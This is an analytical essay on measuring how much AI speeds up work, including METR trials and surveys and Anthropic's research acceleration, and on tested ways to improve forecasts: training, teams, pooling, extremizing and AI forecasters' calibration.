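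Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 70% of the time on three of them and 10% on the other seven. Across all ten, AI would save 28% of the time. If she withholds those three from the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if METR assigns the other seven at random.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people from doing tasks without AI.

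METR thinks these problems mostly hid gains and that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. But a developer's refusal to work without AI shows only that they expect it to help or enjoy using it. Developers in the first trial would have had the same reason to refuse, even though AI was slowing them down.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys avoid the problem of getting people to work without AI, but they rely on the kind of belief that was wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

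Both answers can be right. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken her a week. She worked 40 times as fast, but she would never have spent a week on the chart, and it may hardly matter to her project. A manager who forecast her team's useful output by multiplying it by the gain in speed would promise far too much.

Respondents may have exaggerated the gain in value too. Seven people reported a gain of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the change. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

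The median survey respondent also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. METR could check this forecast by asking the same people again, but that would show only whether they had correctly predicted their own opinions.

Counting output has a similar weakness, because the same increase in output can come from very different gains per hour. METR (2026) considered what it would mean if researchers at Anthropic produced eight times as much code as before. If code is of little use without other work, such as choosing experiments, researchers will spend less of their time on coding as it gets faster. They would then have to write code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and their research output would rise 2.75 times. If code can easily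 replace other work, they will spend more of their time on coding, and writing code 4.2 times as fast would be enough.

### Research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than the people in METR's survey. Earlier in 2026, its researchers estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a likely overstatement. By October, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence because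 people answered with little thought.

METR's own estimate was that Anthropic as a whole was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. A 12-fold gain for individuals would not necessarily contradict this. If a researcher does half of her work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, she gets only 1.8 times as much done. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not increase.

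The main public evidence for the estimate is a combined score on many benchmarks. From October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes another reading, offered by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the increase to about 1.4 times the earlier rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

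He may be right, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found more persuasive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement defending this decision by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. McCandlish accepted that withholding the evidence made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. His reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public.

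METR takes no payment from AI companies but relies on their cooperation for access. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Releasing the evidence would not settle everything, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. For now, the estimate is the judgement of informed people who saw more than anyone else outside the company, so it deserves more weight than a Slack poll but less than a reproducible result.

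The dispute matters partly because Anthropic had promised stronger security once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it stated publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was true on that calculation, but nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold in July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's reviewers also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since declared that it has crossed the threshold.

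Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi. If METR is right, Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would help research. The experts in the 2025 trial had instead overestimated how much it would help programmers.

### Failure rates without forecasts

The most quoted figures behind reports that most company AI projects fail do not include what anybody predicted, so they cannot show that managers expect too much.

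In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, by James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry. People often cite it for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but that figure comes from earlier estimates by others. The study's own evidence was interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which can't show how often they fail.

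*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the source of the claim that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 public projects. It found that 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. A tool that saved time but had no visible effect on the accounts could also count as a failure.

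Newer surveys use other definitions. S&P Global Market Intelligence found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Abandoning a project can be good management if a cheap trial shows that the idea does not work.

Even if 95% of pilots did fail, that would not prove that managers were too optimistic. If a company runs 20 pilots at $1 million each and one returns $30 million, it makes a $10 million profit, and its managers may have expected most to fail. But if they had given each pilot a 40% chance of success and only one succeeded, they would almost certainly have been overconfident. A researcher would need to collect managers' estimates before the pilots began.

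### Rewrites that took days or months

Some software projects in 2026 finished far sooner than past experience implied. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that one engineer, backed by a team, did most of this with about $120,000 worth of AI. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

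That estimate would make the work three to seven times as fast as before. It is a guess about how long the job would have taken without AI, which the developers in METR's first trial got badly wrong. But the error would have to be enormous to account for half a million lines in 11 days, so it is reasonable to conclude without a randomised trial that AI made that project faster.

These projects make old records a poor reference class for similar work. But rewrites suit AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do. Suppose a new payments system at a bank used to take six months of programming, followed by six months of security checks and negotiation with regulators. If AI cuts the programming to two weeks and nothing else changes, the project takes six and a half months. A manager relying on old records would forecast a year, and one who had just read about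 Bun might promise a month.

Reference class forecasting avoids part of this problem, since it uses the ratio of actual to estimated time, not the time itself. The old ratios could still apply if planners adjusted their estimates correctly for AI. But planners now have to guess how much AI will help, and projects that ended by 2014 don't show how wrong such guesses tend to be.

New records go out of date quickly too. At the doubling time METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. A company that spends two years collecting 20 finished projects will have learned mostly about tools it no longer uses. If it keeps only the last three, the average will depend mostly on luck, because projects can differ so much. Of the two rewrites, Sumner's produced more than six times as many lines a day as GitHub's.

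Published successes also make AI projects look faster than they are, because few people write about a rewrite they abandoned. Suppose 100 teams attempt similar rewrites, the median team takes six months, and teams commonly take half or twice as long. The five fastest would take about six weeks on average. If only those five publish their results, a reader will expect to finish in a quarter of the time a typical team needs. A survey that counts every project without a visible profit as a failure makes AI projects look less successful than they are, so averaging success stories with failure rates would not give a sensible forecast.

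### Time estimates made by AI

Companies could also ask the AI how long a job will take. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would take. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved about 80% of that time. Anthropic calculated that gains of this size could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity growth.

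Anthropic later measured how often Claude failed at its tasks and cut its productivity forecast roughly in half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Failures reduce the time saved because the person may have to start again. With an 80% saving, a 90-minute job takes 18 minutes. If the AI fails at one job in three, and the person then spends the full 90 minutes doing it herself, the average time per job rises to 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%.

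Claude was estimating how long people would take, which is a different skill from predicting its own running time. To predict its running time, an agent must allow for its own mistakes and repeated attempts. Its accuracy should be easier to measure than a programmer's, because a company can run the same agent on the same task many times, without it remembering earlier attempts, and compare each prediction with the actual running time.

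## Tests of ways to improve forecasts

Researchers can test ways to improve forecasts by assigning many people at random to different methods and scoring them all on the same events. The largest trials of this kind took place between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament funded by a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports two years of results from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

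### Training, teams and selection

Participants gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Some began each year with about 45 minutes of training in how to look for reference classes, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams. In the second year the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the top 2%, into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters.

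The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The published scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used so far.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
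| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Teamwork helped more than training. Training improved scores overall in both years. In the second year, however, its effect was statistically significant only in the middle weeks, and trained teams began slightly worse than untrained ones. The project tested training for two more years, and in each of the four years, trained people who worked alone scored 6% to 12% better than untrained people who worked alone.

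Selection seems to have helped most, but its test was the weakest because the superforecasters were chosen for their performance, not at random. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck does not explain their lead, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of the next two years.

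Forecasters who use good methods can still score worse than others on a single question. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

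*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the tournament's data to work out why the methods helped. Suppose people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads, which has a 25% chance. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and this error is bias. Someone who bases her forecast on an unrelated toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her answers average 25%, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and this variation is noise.

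Training in the tournament worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Among people working alone, the reduction in noise lowered the Brier score by 6.2%, while the reduction in bias lowered it by only 0.8%, although the lessons had warned about biases. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, and it still improved accuracy more by reducing noise. The bias was mostly a tendency to overestimate the chance that the status quo would change. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have more often underestimated change, so training that corrected the tournament forecasters' bias could make AI forecasts worse.

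AI timelines also extend far beyond the periods these tests covered. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was about 18 years away, or 16 times as long as the longest question stayed open. Hindustan Times cites a finding that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not 300 days in advance as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance, but 300 days is still far short of 18 years.

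### Pooling several forecasts

A group's forecasts usually have to become one number before anyone can act on them. Suppose five people give a 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance that an AI system will pass some test next year. The median is 20% and the mean is 20.2%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

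(0.0101 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.429 × 0.667)^(1/5) ≈ 0.152

Converting back gives 0.152/1.152, or about 13%.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers much more influence than the median or mean does. If the most sceptical person had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the median would stay at 20% and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 6%. This extra influence is sensible if she has strong evidence, but harmful if she picked the number carelessly.

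Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, mention that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, did slightly better in the tournament. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean, with the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. If one of them is right and we have no idea which, the chance is the ordinary mean of 5.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Disagreements about AI can be like this, for example when two forecasters hold incompatible theories of whether automated research will lead to runaway progress.

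Averaging forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose 100 forecasters are each 10 points too low on a benchmark question, and each also makes an independent error of typically 20 points in either direction. Averaging shrinks the independent error to about 2 points but leaves the shared 10-point error unchanged. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved real forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some more complex methods also reduced bias.

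### Pushing the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

A pooled forecast can be too cautious even if every individual forecast is sound. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and four forecasters have each seen a different clue that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each correctly says 60%, so every method of averaging gives 60%. But someone who had seen all four clues would multiply the odds by 1.5 four times and say 84%.

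Baron and colleagues correct for this by replacing the pooled probability *p* with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *a* is greater than 1. In the example, an *a* of 4 turns 60% into 84%. On 80 questions from the tournament, the best *a* for the mean forecast was 2.4 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert and 3.1 among the others, who presumably each knew a smaller part of the available evidence. The correction lowered Brier scores by 21% and 29%. Those gains are flattering, because the researchers chose *a* to fit the same questions that they scored.

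If the four forecasters had all seen the same clue, the right combined forecast would be 60%, because raising it to 84% would count that clue four times. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that the best correction depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. People who forecast AI progress tend to read the same reports and look at the same charts, so their information probably overlaps a lot.

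The correction does the most harm when the group shares an error. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, experts gave a 25% chance to the score that AI later achieved on the exam benchmark MMLU. With an *a* of 2, the correction would have lowered their forecast to 10% and worsened its Brier score from 0.56 to 0.81.

Moving a forecast away from 50% can also make it worse. Suppose events of some type happen 10% of the time and a group's average forecast for one such event is 20%. The group has evidence that this event is more likely than usual, so a correction should raise the forecast, but the formula with an *a* of 2 lowers it to 6%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends moving forecasts away from the base rate instead. Its method made the average forecast less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. But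 forecasters do not agree on a base rate for milestones such as human-level AI.

### Aids for individual forecasters

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's answer may be wrong. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. Writing down a reason against the chosen answer made people's confidence more realistic, but writing one in favour had no effect. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people who read research on the death penalty were just as partial when told to be unbiased, but became less partial when told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been reversed.

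Asking for a range in several steps can reduce overprecision. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked 79 specialists in public health and ecology for the lowest realistic value of a quantity, then the highest, then a best guess, then how sure they were that the range contained the answer. When the researchers rescaled the answers to 80% ranges, these contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still too low. The advantage over a three-step version was only just statistically significant.

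A similar step may help AI systems. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that asking a language model for a range before its final probability worked slightly better than asking for the probability directly. Having the model write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome worsened its forecasts, with the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rising from 0.135 to 0.199.

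In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested this in 2010 on people who had read a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. The trial did not measure accuracy, and lowering confidence helps only people who are overconfident. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) asked people to describe how their own projects might go badly, but this did not change when the participants predicted they would finish. The participants seem to have dismissed the pessimistic scenarios as implausible.

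Plotting growth on a logarithmic scale has mixed results as well. It made people's estimates of exponential growth more accurate in the experiment by Hutzler's team, but in 2020 Alessandro Romano and colleagues found that many Americans could not read such a graph. When asked a basic question about a chart of Covid deaths, 84% of people shown an ordinary scale answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown a logarithmic one. AI forecasters use logarithmic charts routinely and would presumably read them better, but a straight line on such a chart does not show whether the growth will continue.

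### AI systems as forecasters

In mid-2025, o3, the best of the 12 models that Lu tested, was still clearly less accurate than expert human forecasters. A straight line through the models' scores implied that they would catch up before May 2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, announced that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

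The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. This does not show that they perform equally well, because a modest difference in either direction could go undetected.

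Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament team and sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

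Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated. The tournament results support this objection, because teamwork cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about a fifth. However, the benchmark uses the median of the superforecasters' separate answers, which provides some of the benefit of a group, though not that of discussion.

Another objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. A system that repeats the market will score well without adding information. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on the market and did no better than it. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is easy to test by withholding the prices.

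On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, competing live against humans. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and that it beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions looked only about four months ahead. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but concludes that AI is now close to skilled human forecasters, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour.

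### Biases of AI forecasters

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of older news articles before answering.

| Model | Share of 90% ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
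| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

All 11 models were overprecise, though less so than most people in the old trivia experiments. If errors follow a bell curve, Gemini's ranges should have been about 1.3 times as wide and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. The models did worst on very large quantities. More reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at a medium setting.

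AI agents can also be too confident about their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, agents could test their work on some cases, while hidden cases determined their final score. The same model then read the log of a completed attempt and forecast the hidden score, and its forecasts were too high. On tasks where the hidden cases were designed to differ from the visible ones, the agents expected only 27% of the drop in score between the two. If an agent scored 90 on the visible cases and 50 on the hidden ones, a typical forecast would have been about 79.

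Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and LLaMA 3.3 on scientific advances made after their training data ended. When asked whether an advance would happen, none of the models got more than 53% right, but always answering "no" would have got 57%. The models' stated confidence was much too high. They also dated advances too late, with a median error of four months for LLaMA 3.3, six and a half for GPT-5.4 and 26 for GPT-4o.

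The late dates are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because the researchers could score dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of several advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and answers "five years" for each. If researchers check after two years, every advance they can score will have arrived at least three years before her date. One question avoids this problem. In spring 2026 the researchers asked the models when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, but this is a single outcome.

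*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes an overly cautious forecast by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, the agent calculated from the primary that about 1.34 million would, but gave a probability of only 25%. More than two million voted. Human experts found this case among 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent was too confident, giving an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year. It fell by about 5%. Striking errors are to be expected among an agent's worst forecasts, so this selection can't show whether the agent is too cautious in general.

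### What has been tried on questions about AI

Researchers have done some testing of selecting forecasters and pooling their forecasts on questions about AI progress, and neither method removed the tendency to underestimate it. Superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results less accurately than subject experts did, and the median forecasts of expert panels were often too low. None of the trials described above of training, stepwise ranges, premortems or considering the opposite used questions about AI progress.

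Training might even make forecasts about AI less accurate. In the tournament, forecasts that people justified with comparison classes were more accurate than others. But forecasters who relied on the historical rate were badly wrong about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be an unusual field where starting from base rates works less well than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. It also reports the alternative view that the misses are one large correlated error, which need not recur.

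Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, shortly before an AI solved a Millennium problem, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of that happening that year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not seem to help. Researchers told the blog that it then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same evidence. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. However, the people answered after the events and may have remembered some of them, despite instructions to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that now win tournaments.

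A proper trial of training would be cheap. Researchers could recruit several hundred forecasters, train a random half of them, and ask everyone each month to forecast ranges for the next quarter's benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. The trial would need to run for several years, because one strong new model can change most of the scores at once, and in a year of fast progress any method that raises forecasts would seem to improve accuracy.
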